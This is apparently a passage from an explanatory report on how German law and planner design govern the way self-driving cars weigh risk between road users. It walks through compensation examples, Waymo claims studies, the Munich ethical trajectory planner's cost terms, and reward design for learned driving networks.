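In the injury case, each person needs care costing €4,000 a month for life and can never work again. The child has 75 years left to live, the worker 42 and the pensioner nine. The child would have earned €2,500 a month from age 20 to 67, and the worker would also have retired at 67. Each receives €500,000 for pain and suffering. In the death case, the funeral costs €8,000, each close relative receives €10,000 for grief, and the worker's family loses €1,500 a month in support until he would have retired. The example leaves out hospital bills, inflation and interest.

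| | Child, 8 | Worker, 40 | Pensioner, 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury: care | €3,600,000 | €2,016,000 | €432,000 |
| Injury: lost earnings | €1,410,000 | €972,000 | €0 |
| Injury: pain and suffering | €500,000 | €500,000 | €500,000 |
| **Injury: total** | **€5,510,000** | **€3,488,000** | **€932,000** |
| Death: funeral and grief | €28,000 | €38,000 | €28,000 |
| Death: lost support | €0 | €486,000 | €0 |
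| **Death: total** | **€28,000** | **€524,000** | **€28,000** |

For a lifelong injury, the child receives almost six times as much as the pensioner. If either dies, their relatives receive the same amount, although the child has lost far more years of life. Schwartz's point that damages for a young victim would probably be higher therefore holds for lasting injuries and for the death of a young parent, but not for the death of a child. In this example, the insurer also pays far less if any of the three dies than if they are injured for life, so payouts would be a very bad source of weights for a planner.

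Compensation rises with the victim's income. If the worker earned twice as much, his lost earnings would rise by €972,000. A child has no income yet, so German courts estimate what she would have earned, partly from her parents' occupations and her siblings' education. A lawyer's child may therefore receive more than a cleaner's child for the same injury.

Sex can affect compensation through life expectancy and wages. If a girl's life expectancy is five years longer than a boy's, her care costs €240,000 more in this example. If an assessor used a lower average wage for women, say €2,000 a month instead of €2,500, the estimate of her lost earnings would fall by €282,000. English courts convert yearly losses into a lump sum using the Ogden tables, a standard set of actuarial tables with separate figures for men and women.

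German law normally requires the payer to cover future losses in regular instalments, so an insurer would spread most of the child's €5.5 million over her lifetime. The law also caps strict liability for deaths and injuries at €10 million per accident for self-driving cars, twice the usual limit. The cap is higher if more than eight paying passengers in the vehicle are hurt. If one crash injured two children as badly as the child in the table, their claims would total €11.02 million, and each would receive about €5 million under the cap. To get the rest, they would have to prove fault or a defect under other laws. They would therefore gain from examining the planner, which few victims with a solvent insurer to pay them would.

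### Limits on using sex and race

Some lawmakers and courts have restricted these distinctions, mainly those based on sex and race. The best-known European ruling concerns the premiums policyholders pay, not victims' compensation. A 2004 EU directive banned insurers from using sex to set individual premiums and benefits, but let member states allow exceptions where accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. The Belgian consumer association Test-Achats challenged a Belgian law that used this option, and on 1 March 2011 the EU Court of Justice struck the option down, effective 21 December 2012.

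The court's reasoning in *Test-Achats* was fairly narrow. The directive treated men and women as comparable for insurance purposes, and an exception with no end date worked against its aim of equal treatment. Insurers may still charge by age. The ruling will matter less for robotaxis, which have no driver whose sex could affect the premium.

It is more useful as an analogy. The court struck down the exception even though it required accurate statistics. A carmaker that used age or sex to predict injuries would therefore be unwise to rely on accuracy as a complete defence, though the court was interpreting a different law.

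Since 2020, section 3361 of California's Civil Code has prohibited reducing damages for lost earnings because of race, ethnicity or gender. Under that rule, nobody could deduct €282,000 from the girl's claim on the basis of women's average wages. The section covers lost earnings, so it doesn't obviously prevent the use of separate life expectancy tables by race or gender. In *McMillan v. City of New York* (2008), a federal judge in New York refused to let the city use a shorter life expectancy for Black men to reduce the damages of a man paralysed in a ferry crash.

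None of these rules stops a court from considering age when it sets damages, and it is hard to see how one could, since an injured child needs care for longer than an injured pensioner. Damages compensate a known person for a loss that has already happened, so a legal system can award the child six times as much as the pensioner and still forbid the car to favour either of them.

### What the claims studies measure

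Insurers' published research on self-driving cars is mostly about how often they crash or cause claims. Swiss Re, a reinsurer (a company that insures other insurers), has produced two studies with Waymo. The first covered 3.8 million driverless miles in San Francisco and Phoenix, and Waymo (2023) reported no injury claims. Property damage claims came to 0.78 per million miles, compared with 3.26 for human drivers. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) points out that this comparison is weaker because Swiss Re had to estimate how far its human customers drove each year.

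The second study, by Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, in *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles*, covered 25.3 million miles and added Los Angeles and Austin. It compared third-party liability claims against Waymo with Swiss Re's data on human drivers, which drew on more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles. Waymo's announcement, as reposted by Human Progress, gives the counts:

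- **Property damage:** nine claims, against 78 expected for human drivers over the same distance (88% fewer).
- **Bodily injury:** two claims, against 26 expected (92% fewer). Both were still open at the time.

Part of this gap might have come from comparing new cars with old ones, so the researchers made a second comparison, with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo (2024) notes that these had features such as automatic emergency braking. The reductions were almost as large, at 86% for property damage and 90% for injuries.

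Engadget's *Waymo's driverless cars are apparently an insurance company's dream* describes the study as a "non-paid partnership" between the two companies. Employees of both companies helped write it, and Waymo had an interest in the result. The gap is too large for modest errors in the baseline to explain. But the study is getting old. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites 170.7 million Waymo miles by the end of 2025, nearly seven times as many as the claims study covered.

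*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a newer study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by car insurers, uses crash reports instead of insurance claims. It compares the reports that federal rules require for automated vehicles with state records of crashes reported to the police. To make the two comparable, the researchers kept only the crashes that a person would typically report. They discarded about a quarter of the automated-vehicle reports because these were duplicates, covered incidents off public roads or did not describe real crashes, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026).

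IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts Waymo's crash rate 68% below that of human drivers. Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement* reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over nearly 50 million miles up to December 2024, with 81% fewer injury crashes for Waymo. The study could estimate these rates only because Waymo, unlike other major robotaxi companies, publishes its mileage.

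Some insurers want more data before they change their prices. *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that NAMIC, an American association of mutual insurers, is still waiting for credible data on the frequency, severity and causes of claims, and on repair costs. Such data would help an insurer set a premium, but NAMIC's list doesn't include the age or sex of the people hurt.

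The headline results of the Swiss Re and IIHS studies don't break down injuries by age or sex, and two injury claims would have been too few for a useful breakdown. At the same rate, the 271.3 million miles that Waymo had driven by June 2026 would have produced about 21 injury claims. If, with equal treatment, half of those should come from people over 50, a standard statistical test would detect a difference only if at least 16 of the 21 came from the same age group. Even then, the cause might be that one group walks near the cars more often or gets hurt more easily, rather than how the planner weighs each person's risk.

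## Putting the rules into a planner with a written cost function

If engineers wrote a planner's cost function by hand, anyone with the code can look up how it compares different people. Crash and claims records will need years more data before they can show how a planner treats them. Engineers can code a ranking in the German rules as an ordered comparison, a ban as an input they leave out, and a limit as a constraint that removes paths before the planner scores them.

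### Rankings, bans and limits as code

Rule 7 of the German ethics code ranks people above property. A planner can follow it by comparing paths on risk to people and looking at property damage only to break a tie. Mathematicians call this a lexicographic comparison, because dictionaries sort words the same way, going to the second letter only when the first letters match. Geisslinger and colleagues cite a 2020 planner by Wang and colleagues that is built on this idea.

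Suppose a car has three paths left, with these invented figures:

| Path | Risk to people | Property damage |
|---|---|---|
| Scrape a parked van | 0.0400 | €50,000 |
| Brake in lane | 0.0401 | €0 |
| Swerve into the next lane | 0.0800 | €0 |

A strict comparison sends the car into the van, because 0.0400 is lower than 0.0401. That gap is much smaller than any realistic error in the estimates. Calculated risks almost never tie exactly, so property would almost never count. An engineer can fix this by adding a tolerance, so that the planner keeps every path whose risk to people is within 0.001 of the lowest, then takes the one that does the least property damage. The car now brakes in its lane. But the engineer must choose how much extra risk a person may bear to save a van, and rule 7 gives no figure for that.

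The alternative is to add all the harms into one total and give harm to people a very large weight. If the greatest possible harm to a person counts as €1 million, the car again brakes in its lane. But if something blocks that path, swerving scores €80,000 and hitting the van €90,000, so the car swerves, which spares the van but doubles the risk to people compared with hitting it. At €5 million, the car would hit the van. A weighted sum therefore follows the ranking only while the weight is large enough for whatever property is nearby.

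The ban on personal characteristics is easier to write. Engineers leave age and sex out of the planner's inputs, and an inspector can check the list of inputs. That list has to cover every component, including the one that predicts where people will walk. Even then, a permitted input such as walking speed can act as a proxy for age.

A constraint removes paths from the planner's options. For example, von Ungern-Sternberg's suggestion that a car should stay on the roadway in a dilemma would become a constraint that removes every path across the kerb. Because constraints can remove every available path, the code also needs to specify the order in which they are relaxed.

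It is debatable whether some rules should be costs or absolute limits. A chapter in the 2015 collection *Autonomes Fahren* first tries adding traffic law to a ranked list, so that a car must obey it unless a higher rule conflicts with it. But human drivers roll through stop signs and cross the centre line to pass a double-parked car, and Google's early cars had trouble at four-way junctions because they waited for others to stop properly. The chapter concludes that traffic law influences drivers more like an extra cost than an absolute limit. Bonnefon and colleagues likewise recommend working out when a self-driving car should be allowed to break a traffic rule. The ban on weighting by age should not be a cost, because other costs could then outweigh it, and the statute makes no exception for such cases.

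### How the Munich planner sorts its paths

The planner that Geisslinger and colleagues built in Munich uses all three forms. It describes each position by its distance along the planned route and sideways from it. It combines a set of sideways positions with a set of target speeds and draws a smooth curve from the car's current position to each combination. In his doctoral dissertation, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger (2024) uses curves that cover the next two seconds and plans again every tenth of a second. He found that one second was too short to judge the risk of overtaking before the car began to overtake.

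The planner has no default path and has to calculate and score braking in the lane just as it does a swerve. Geisslinger et al. pointed out this difference from the trolley problem in 2021. Wörner's programmer therefore could not avoid writing an instruction.

The planner takes its path from the best validity level that isn't empty. From best to worst, the levels are:

1. The path is valid.
2. The path exceeds the maximum acceptable risk.
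3. The path, as planned, leads to a collision.
4. The car cannot physically drive the path.

The planner considers comfort and progress only at level 1, where it can accept a little extra risk for a quicker journey. The priority of safety over comfort therefore depends on weights in ordinary driving and becomes an ordered comparison only when no valid path is left.

The maximum acceptable risk can't settle an unavoidable-harm decision if every path exceeds it, so it is more useful earlier, before harm becomes unavoidable. In one of Geisslinger's simulations, a car follows a slow scooter on a country road while lorries come the other way. Without a limit, the car overtakes, because the time saved outweighs the risk in its cost function. With the limit at one ten-millionth on the planner's risk scale, it stays behind the scooter. The limit is one way to code the caution that Koopman wants from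 robotaxis without a separate rule for scooters.

### Estimating harm from speed, mass and angle

To estimate the harm from a collision, the planner first works out how abruptly the impact would change each party's speed. For road user A, hit by road user B, the formula is:

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 · v_A · v_B · cos α)

Here m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between the two directions of travel. The square root gives the two parties' relative speed. Multiplying it by the fraction gives each party's change in velocity, which is larger for the lighter one. If a car of 1,500 kg hits a standing pedestrian of 75 kg at 10 metres per second, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 9.5 metres per second and the car's by about 0.5.

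A second formula turns this change into harm:

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁ · Δv − c_area))

H is the probability of an injury of grade 3 or above on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which roughly means a serious injury or worse. It follows an S-shaped curve that climbs towards 1 as the change in speed grows. For the same change in speed, H is higher for pedestrians and cyclists than for people in vehicles. The constants c₀ and c₁ come from the American crash records, and c_area depends on which part of a vehicle takes the impact.

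In the crash records, crashes on the driver's side looked worse than identical crashes on the other side, only because the driver's seat is occupied more often. Geisslinger and colleagues corrected this unintended bias by making the two sides symmetrical.

Neither formula includes age, sex or property. Leaving out property goes further than rule 7 requires, because when two paths are equally dangerous to people, the risk terms do not favor the one that spares a parked van. The formulas also leave out animals, although the ethics code covers them.

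The harm scale fits the "life first" part of the German rule less well. Geisslinger and colleagues chose not to decide whether death is worse than a lifelong disability, and the probability of a serious injury doesn't distinguish a broken thigh from a fatal head injury. The risks of serious injury and death rise together with the force of the impact, so the planner will often choose the same path whichever of the two risks it uses. But a manufacturer that wanted to be sure of complying would probably need a separate estimate of the risk of death.

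The planner also does not account for how many people are inside a vehicle. It assigns one risk value to each road user, so a full bus gets one value, as does a car with only a driver, while three pedestrians get three. This is a strange way to decide whether numbers may count, and it seems to come from what sensors can detect rather than from a view about offsetting.

### The four cost terms

With a risk R for every road user on every path, the planner still has to decide which distribution of risk is best. It combines four terms, where n is the number of risk values:

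- **Total risk:** J_B = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ) / n. This is the average risk, which the researchers call the Bayes principle.
- **Equality:** J_E is the average difference in risk between two road users, taken over all pairs.
- **Worst case:** J_M = (highest H)^γ. This looks only at the worst harm that anyone could suffer on the path, however unlikely it is. The exponent γ is at least 1 and shrinks the term, which would otherwise swamp the others.
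- **Responsibility:** J_R = r₁R₁ + r₂R₂ + … + rₙRₙ. Each r lies between 0 and just under 1, and it is higher for people who bear more responsibility for the danger.

The planner adds the first three terms, each multiplied by a weight w, and subtracts the last:

J_risk = w_B · J_B + w_E · J_E + w_M · J_M − (w_B / n) · J_R

This is the version in Geisslinger's dissertation. One preprint of the original paper prints J_B again in place of J_R, which would cancel out the total risk. That is a misprint, since Geisslinger and colleagues had J_R in their version of July 2022. A more important difference is that neither earlier version divides J_R by n. Without the division, a pedestrian with a high r could count negatively in the sum, and the planner could lower the sum by putting her in more danger.

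The planner combines the terms because each has a weakness on its own, and Geisslinger gives an example for each. Minimising total risk can put all of it on one person. With only the equality term, the planner would choose certain, maximum harm to two people over a 10% chance of slight harm to one of them, because the first option leaves them equally badly off. With only the worst-case term, it would accept certain, fairly serious injuries to two people to avoid a 50% chance of something worse.

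According to *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Kirchmair and Paulo objected in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (2023) that some of the approach's principles are out of context and that the principles can directly oppose each other. The second point is true, but the principles are weighted because they can conflict. The first objection is stronger. The worst-case term, which ignores probability, goes back to the philosopher John Rawls, who was writing about the basic institutions of a society. It is much less clear that anyone should ignore probability when choosing a path for the next two seconds.

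The responsibility term gives a road user's risk less weight if they are breaking traffic law, are driving something heavy and fast, or had more room to avoid the collision. To detect rule-breaking, the planner calculates the area each road user could legally reach within the next few seconds. If the possible collision lies outside that area, the road user bears some responsibility for it.

A cyclist who runs a red light would therefore get less protection than one who waits. As with pedestrians who cross on red, German law doesn't settle whether a car may treat the two differently. The planner also can't detect why someone broke a rule. Geisslinger and colleagues admit that a careless pedestrian differs from one who runs into the road because someone is chasing her, and they leave the values of r open.

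### A worked example

Suppose a car has two paths left, and each endangers one pedestrian and the car's only occupant. The figures are invented, nobody bears responsibility, and γ is 1.

| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian: probability × harm | 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12 | 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04 |
| Occupant: probability × harm | 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01 | 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.10 |
| Total-risk term | (0.12 + 0.01) / 2 = **0.065** | (0.04 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.07 |
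| Equality term | 0.12 − 0.01 = 0.11 | 0.10 − 0.04 = **0.06** |
| Worst-case term | **0.40** | 0.80 |
| Sum of all three | **0.575** | 0.93 |
| Sum without the worst case | 0.175 | **0.13** |

The car takes path A when the weights are equal and path B when the worst-case term is removed. Choosing path A over path B triples the pedestrian's risk but cuts the occupant's to a tenth.

Nothing in the table refers to anyone's age or sex, so both versions of the planner comply with the ban on personal characteristics. They still choose different victims. The ban rules out certain reasons for choosing a path, but the weights determine which path the planner takes, and German law doesn't set them.

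The worst-case term dominates here because it leaves out probability. Its values are 0.40 for path A and 0.80 for path B, while the other terms are around 0.1. Even if an engineer cut its weight to an eighth of the others', the planner would still choose path A. The term is meant to protect whoever would be worst off, but here it triples that person's overall risk. The worst outcome on either path is the 0.80 harm to the pedestrian on path B, which has a 5% chance of happening. To avoid it, the planner chooses path A, where the same pedestrian has a 30% chance of a lesser injury.

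### Who sets the weights

In the original paper, Geisslinger and colleagues gave the terms equal weights as an example and said that society should decide the real ones. Geisslinger later ran an online survey to find out what people want. Each of its nine questions showed two options and two people, with a collision probability and a level of harm for each person. Unlike players of the Moral Machine, participants knew nothing else about the people. Geisslinger then calculated which weights for the three terms best matched each participant's answers.

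He excluded people who had clicked through too fast, which left 247 participants. On average, they gave total risk a weight of 53%, the worst case 35% and equality 12%. Some weighting of these terms fitted all nine answers for 81% of participants, compared with about 7% if people had answered at random, so the terms seem to capture how people think about such choices.

The averages are much less convincing as a basis for a rule. Most participants were German, and most were men in their twenties. Their answers varied widely, and Geisslinger concedes that a mean is a compromise rather than a consensus. In the worked example, the planner using his survey weights chooses path A, at a cost of 0.19 against 0.32. If the same people had been told that the worst-case term would triple the pedestrian's risk, they might not have given that term a third of the weight.

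### Results from 2,000 simulated scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues compared three planners. The "ethical" planner used the cost terms above, the "selfish" planner minimised only the risk to its own car, and the "standard" planner had no risk term. They ran each through 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of traffic situations for testing planners. Some scenarios came from recorded traffic in countries including the United States, Germany and China, and others were hand-made to be dangerous.

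The other road users in these simulations follow fixed paths and never react to the car. The responsibility term depends on how people respond to each other, so the tests leave it out and don't show how it would work.

In the original runs, the ethical planner exposed its own car to about as much risk as the selfish planner did, but exposed pedestrians and cyclists to much less. This comparison used the 100 highest risk values for each group, since most other values were close to zero. Geisslinger repeated the simulations with the survey weights and also ran each cost term alone. The figures below are the total harm from all simulated crashes, on the scale where 1 is the greatest possible harm to one road user. The figures for "others" include vulnerable road users.

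| Planner | Own car | Others | Vulnerable road users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical (mixed terms) | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Standard | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Worst case only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |

Taking risk into account at all made by far the biggest difference. Even the selfish planner caused about half as much harm as the standard one, presumably because a car that avoids crashes to protect itself also avoids hitting other people.

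Compared with the selfish planner, the ethical planner cut harm to vulnerable road users by 56%. Total harm fell by only 2%, so most of that reduction was a transfer of harm to other people. Harm to the car's own side rose by 0.51, and harm to people in other vehicles, calculated by subtracting vulnerable road users from "others", rose from 3.16 to 4.23. On these figures, people in other vehicles took on about twice as much of the transferred harm as the car's own side, although the dissertation describes the shift as being from vulnerable road users to the self-driving car.

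The mixture of terms is also hard to justify from this table. A planner that minimised total risk, counting every road user equally, had the lowest total harm and did almost as well for vulnerable road users. A planner using only the worst-case term did hardly better than one that ignored risk, and it harmed vulnerable road users more than the selfish planner did. Small differences may be chance, since few crashes occurred and some scenarios are extreme. In a 2023 competition on CommonRoad scenarios, the winning planners solved only 36% to 50% of them. But the shortfall of the worst-case term is too large to dismiss as chance, and it fits the worked example.

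Adding a maximum acceptable risk helped more than adjusting the weights did. With no limit, the ethical planner's total harm was 15.21. It fell to 12.00 as Geisslinger tightened the limit to one in 100,000, then rose to 12.73 at one in a million. He suspects the rise comes from a flaw in the simulation, where slowing down can cause a crash because the car behind never brakes.

Other researchers can check these results with the public code, TUMFTM's *EthicalTrajectoryPlanning*, which includes the settings for all three planners. A full run takes about two days on a computer with a graphics processor. The ethical scoring needs almost no computing time, so a manufacturer could hardly object that fair weights would slow its planner down. About 62% of the extra work goes into calculating collision probabilities and harm, and another 24% into checking static obstacles such as road boundaries.

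### Does the planner obey the German rules?

Geisslinger compares his planner with the ethics code and the EU regulation and finds that it basically meets their requirements. He seems right that the formulas meet the requirements on personal characteristics, though he notes that the car's sensors might still detect some groups less reliably. It is also easy to check that no term multiplies the occupants' risk by a larger number than anyone else's, as the occupant rule requires. A selfish planner, by contrast, gives no weight to people outside the car, which German law forbids when lives are in danger both inside and outside it.

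His argument about offsetting is weaker. He says that the planner satisfies the ban because it works with probabilities, before anyone knows who will be hurt. But the Ethics Commission accepted such programming only if it lowers the risk to every road user equally. Compared with the standard planner, the ethical one cut harm to its own car by 23%, to others by 65% and to vulnerable road users by 81%. These reductions are unequal, and some people were worse off than under the selfish planner. A planner that trades one person's risk against another's is unlikely to lower everyone's risk equally. If the condition means only that everyone must be better off than without the program, the ethical planner meets it when compared with the standard planner but not when compared with the selfish one.

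Geisslinger handles the Commission's protection of uninvolved people through the responsibility term. This is a reasonable translation, but it leaves that protection untested as well.

### Risk from each road user's point of view

The Munich planner estimates every risk from the information available to its own car. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* argues that this misses part of the danger. Suppose a self-driving car overtakes a slower vehicle through its blind spot and cuts in ahead. The self-driving car has tracked the other vehicle throughout, so it calculates a low risk. The other driver has only just seen the self-driving car and can't tell what it will do next.

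The study therefore calculates two risks for each pair. One is the risk from the self-driving car's point of view, using its uncertainty about where the other vehicle will go. The other is the risk from the other road user's point of view, using that person's estimated uncertainty about the self-driving car. The planner can then minimise one of three costs:

- **Egoistic:** only the risks from the self-driving car's point of view.
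- **Altruistic:** only the risks from the other road users' points of view.
- **Collective:** the average of the two.

The study criticises the Munich planner for ignoring such asymmetries altogether. The criticism is correct about uncertainty but otherwise goes too far, because the Munich harm model gives a pedestrian a far larger share of the impact than the car.

The researchers tested their planner in 683 CommonRoad scenarios: 547 at a T-junction, 71 where traffic merges and 65 from recorded traffic on an American highway. They ran each scenario seven times, once with the egoistic cost and three times with each of the other two costs, assuming in turn that other road users were slightly, moderately and very uncertain about the car's movements.

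Compared with the egoistic cost, the collective cost lowered the risk to every other road user by 8.4% to 22.3% and raised the self-driving car's risk by 7.5% to 8.7%. The altruistic cost did worst overall, because it put the self-driving car at much greater risk without making other people consistently safer than the collective cost did. These results fit quite well with the German texts, which forbid a car to rank outsiders below its occupants but do not require occupants to sacrifice themselves.

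In one left turn at the T-junction, the egoistic car turned in front of an approaching vehicle, while the collective and altruistic cars stopped and let it pass. Considering others did not always make a car more cautious, though. In a merging scenario, the collective car accelerated into a narrow gap when the other drivers could easily predict its movements, and waited for a bigger gap when they could not. Considering others also slowed the collective car only slightly. At the T-junction, it covered about 52 metres on average, less than a metre behind the egoistic car.

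These results depend on information that would be hard to get in a real car. The researchers set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand and used the same level for everyone in a scene, because very few models estimate it. As in the Munich tests, the other vehicles never reacted. The study doesn't report separate results for pedestrians and cyclists, so it can't show whether they benefited as much as people in cars.

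It did reveal a problem that affects both planners. They use the same neural network, Wale-Net, to predict how other road users will move. The researchers found that its predictions were often physically impossible and too confident, especially for the first moments of a prediction, and they replaced those that exceeded an acceleration limit with a simpler calculation. The Munich planner gets its collision probabilities from Wale-Net, so an inspector could confirm that every weight in the planner's cost function is equal and still not know how the car would treat a pedestrian whose path the network had predicted wrongly.

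## Applying the rules to a learned planner

The Munich planner uses a neural network to predict where other people will move, but engineers wrote the formula that compares the risks. In a learned planner, a network also chooses the path. Germany's ban on weighting people by age or sex applies to both planners, but a learned planner may contain no line of code that compares one person's risk with another's.

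### How engineers train a driving network

The simplest method is imitation. Engineers record human drivers and train a network to reproduce what they did. For each recorded moment, the network outputs a path. The training program measures the difference between that path and the one the human took, then adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce it. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), NVIDIA's paper on its driving model of the same name, draws on 80,000 hours of driving in 25 countries. Waymo's *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) uses about 500,000 hours.

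Nothing in this procedure measures harm. If the recorded drivers gave some people more room than others, the network scores better by doing the same. Developers can apply a weighting rule only through the choice of recordings or the way the program scores differences between the network's driving and the recorded driving.

In reinforcement learning, the planner drives in simulation and a reward formula scores the results. Training makes actions that led to high scores more likely. Engineers write the formula, so it resembles a cost function, but on the road the car runs only the trained network and doesn't use the formula.

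*Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) uses a reward that shows how hard it is to read a weight from such a formula. The planner gains 25 points for reaching its destination and loses 15 for leaving the road, 10 for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. The penalty for hitting a cyclist is therefore 1.5 times the penalty for hitting a car. But a crash also ends the drive, so a planner that would otherwise have arrived loses the 25 points too. Ignoring the smaller rewards for speed and progress, it loses 35 points by hitting a car and 40 by hitting a cyclist, a ratio of only 1.14.

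The reward gives the same penalty for leaving the road as for hitting a pedestrian, so on its own it does not favour driving onto an empty verge to avoid her. Li and Okhrin also use a separate measure of risk that treats all road users equally. The finished planner's effective weight depends on all these numbers and on the traffic in its training.

Some developers use a single "end-to-end" network that turns camera images into a path. They usually train it by imitation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an emerging direction in which these networks are then fine-tuned with a reward.

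Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, defends this design on ethical grounds. According to Teslarati, he wrote that "self-driving cars are constantly subject to mini-trolley problems," such as whether to briefly enter an empty oncoming lane to avoid a puddle. He argues that a network trained on human driving learns human values. He prefers this to written rules because "codifying human values is incredibly difficult," as quoted in the blog post *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving*.

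He is probably right about puddles. His argument is much weaker for the German ban, which exists partly to stop cars from acting on values that many people hold. Most players of the Moral Machine wanted to save the young. If drivers act even slightly on a similar preference, a network that copies them perfectly will break the law.

### What Waymo and NVIDIA have built

Waymo's system combines these methods. Waymo started mainly with recordings of human drivers, but it now has far more data from its cars' driverless miles. A model called the Critic flags poor driving in that data. Waymo then generates better alternatives, trains the planner on them and tests the result in simulation. It also trains the planner in the simulator with reinforcement learning.

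Engineers could apply a rule on weighting at several of these points. The Critic looks promising because it is designed to find behaviour that the company doesn't want. Waymo's examples cover safety, compliance with traffic law, smooth turns and comfortable braking, but not unequal treatment. To add it, engineers would have to define it precisely enough for a model to detect.

Waymo's largest models are too big to run in a car, so it trains smaller "student" models to copy them. NVIDIA also offers Alpamayo 2 Super, announced in May 2026, as a teacher for smaller onboard models. If engineers train a rule into the teacher, the car follows it only as well as the student copies it. Copying is likely to be least reliable in rare scenes, where the student has few examples.

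Alpamayo-R1 takes images from two front cameras, writes a short reason for what it is about to do, and plans a path for about the next six seconds. In road tests this took 99 milliseconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 1.4 metres. The written reason is easier to read than the planner's weights, but it may omit factors that affected the path. During training, NVIDIA rewards the model when its reason matches its path, comparing only the manoeuvre, such as slowing or steering left. "Slow down for the pedestrian" would match the path whether or not the pedestrian's age affected how much the car slowed.

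A related NVIDIA system is going into an ordinary car, the Mercedes-Benz CLA. NVIDIA describes the system as an end-to-end network alongside a conventional safety system. A driver must supervise it, so the ban in section 1e of the Road Traffic Act doesn't apply.

### Taking age and sex out of the inputs

Li and Okhrin's planner, like the Munich planner, has a list of inputs that an inspector could check. It receives the positions and relative speeds of up to eight vehicles and four pedestrians or cyclists, but no information about who they are.

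Alpamayo-R1 receives whole images, so it has no "age" input to delete. The images show a pedestrian's height, posture, clothes, hair and any walking frame. If any of these helped predict what the recorded drivers did, training would push the network to use them.

Engineers could blur pedestrians or replace them with identical figures, but this would also remove information the car needs. A small child beside a ball is more likely to run into the road than an adult looking at the traffic. A network that could not tell them apart would have to slow down for everyone or take more risk with the child.

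Waymo's design is a partial alternative, because its perception network outputs a compact list of objects and their attributes, which engineers could restrict. But the network also passes the planner "embeddings", long strings of numbers that carry much richer information about the scene. Deleting an attribute from the list would not delete it from the embeddings, so the ban has to apply to what a network does with an image, which is much harder to check than a list of inputs.

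### Choosing the training data

Developers already choose what their networks learn from. For part of its training data, NVIDIA sorts recordings by type of scene and balances the number from each type. In one type, the car yields to vulnerable road users. In another, they want to cross but the car does not yield, either because it has the right of way or because they let it go first. The balance between the two could affect how readily the car stops. A company could also check that the yielding scenes include enough old people, children and wheelchair users, or add simulated ones.

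This method takes little effort and requires no change to the network, but it only influences the planner's behavior and doesn't guarantee it. Engineers can count the recordings that show an elderly pedestrian, but they can't see how much weight each driver gave to the pedestrian's safety.

The training data also contain the fewest examples of the situations where the rule matters most. People who label recordings for NVIDIA first discard those with illegal or unsafe driving. This sensibly keeps the car from learning to copy bad drivers, but it probably also removes many of the crashes and near misses that most resemble an unavoidable-harm decision. The network then has to extrapolate from ordinary traffic.

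### Adding a penalty to the reward

Engineers can also subtract points for harm. For example, a car following a cyclist might earn 5 points for progress by overtaking closely, but lose 100 points per unit of expected harm (these numbers are invented). The last column shows what would happen if the engineers instead banned any manoeuvre with an expected harm above 0.01.

| Manoeuvre | Progress | Expected harm | Score with penalty | Allowed by the limit? |
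|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtake closely | 5 | 0.04 | 5 − 4 = **1** | No |
| Stay behind | 0 | 0.001 | 0 − 0.1 = **−0.1** | Yes |

The planner with the penalty overtakes, because the progress outweighs the harm. If the engineers double the penalty, overtaking scores −3 and staying behind −0.2, so the car stays behind. If the cyclist is slower and overtaking earns 10 points, overtaking scores 2 and the car overtakes again. The planner with the limit stays behind however much progress is worth.

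NVIDIA's reward for Alpamayo-R1 scores a path by its distance from the human driver's path, with penalties for any collision and for jerky movement. The collision penalty is the same whatever the car hits. The formula therefore ignores age and sex, as German law requires, but it also penalizes hitting a pedestrian no more than hitting a parked van, although the law puts human life first.

Giving every collision the same penalty matters most when every path leads to a collision. In training, the model generates several paths for the same scene. Paths with rewards above the group's average become more likely, and those below it become less likely. Suppose one path hits a pedestrian and loses 10 points for the collision and 1 for jerkiness. The other swerves into a parked van and loses 10 for the collision and 3 for jerkiness. The average is −12, so the first path is one point above average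 and the second is one point below. Training therefore makes the car more likely to hit the pedestrian, because both paths lose the same amount for the collision and that path is smoother.

The distance term could reverse this result if the human driver swerved, but such scenes must be rare in the data. A larger penalty for hitting people than for hitting objects would also fix this example. Still, a reward that works well in ordinary traffic can give the wrong ranking in a dilemma, even if nobody intended it.

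### Training under a limit

In constrained training, engineers set a limit on harm and look for the planner with the highest reward that respects it. If π is the planner's policy (its way of choosing actions), J its expected reward, D its expected harm and η the limit, the task is:

maximise J(π), subject to D(π) ≤ η

The usual method turns this into a penalty that adjusts itself:

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of J(π) − λ · (D(π) − η)

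Training raises the penalty λ while expected harm is above the limit and lowers it when harm falls below. In the cyclist example, the penalty for close overtaking outweighs its 5-point gain once λ passes about 128, because 5 divided by the extra harm of 0.039 is about 128.

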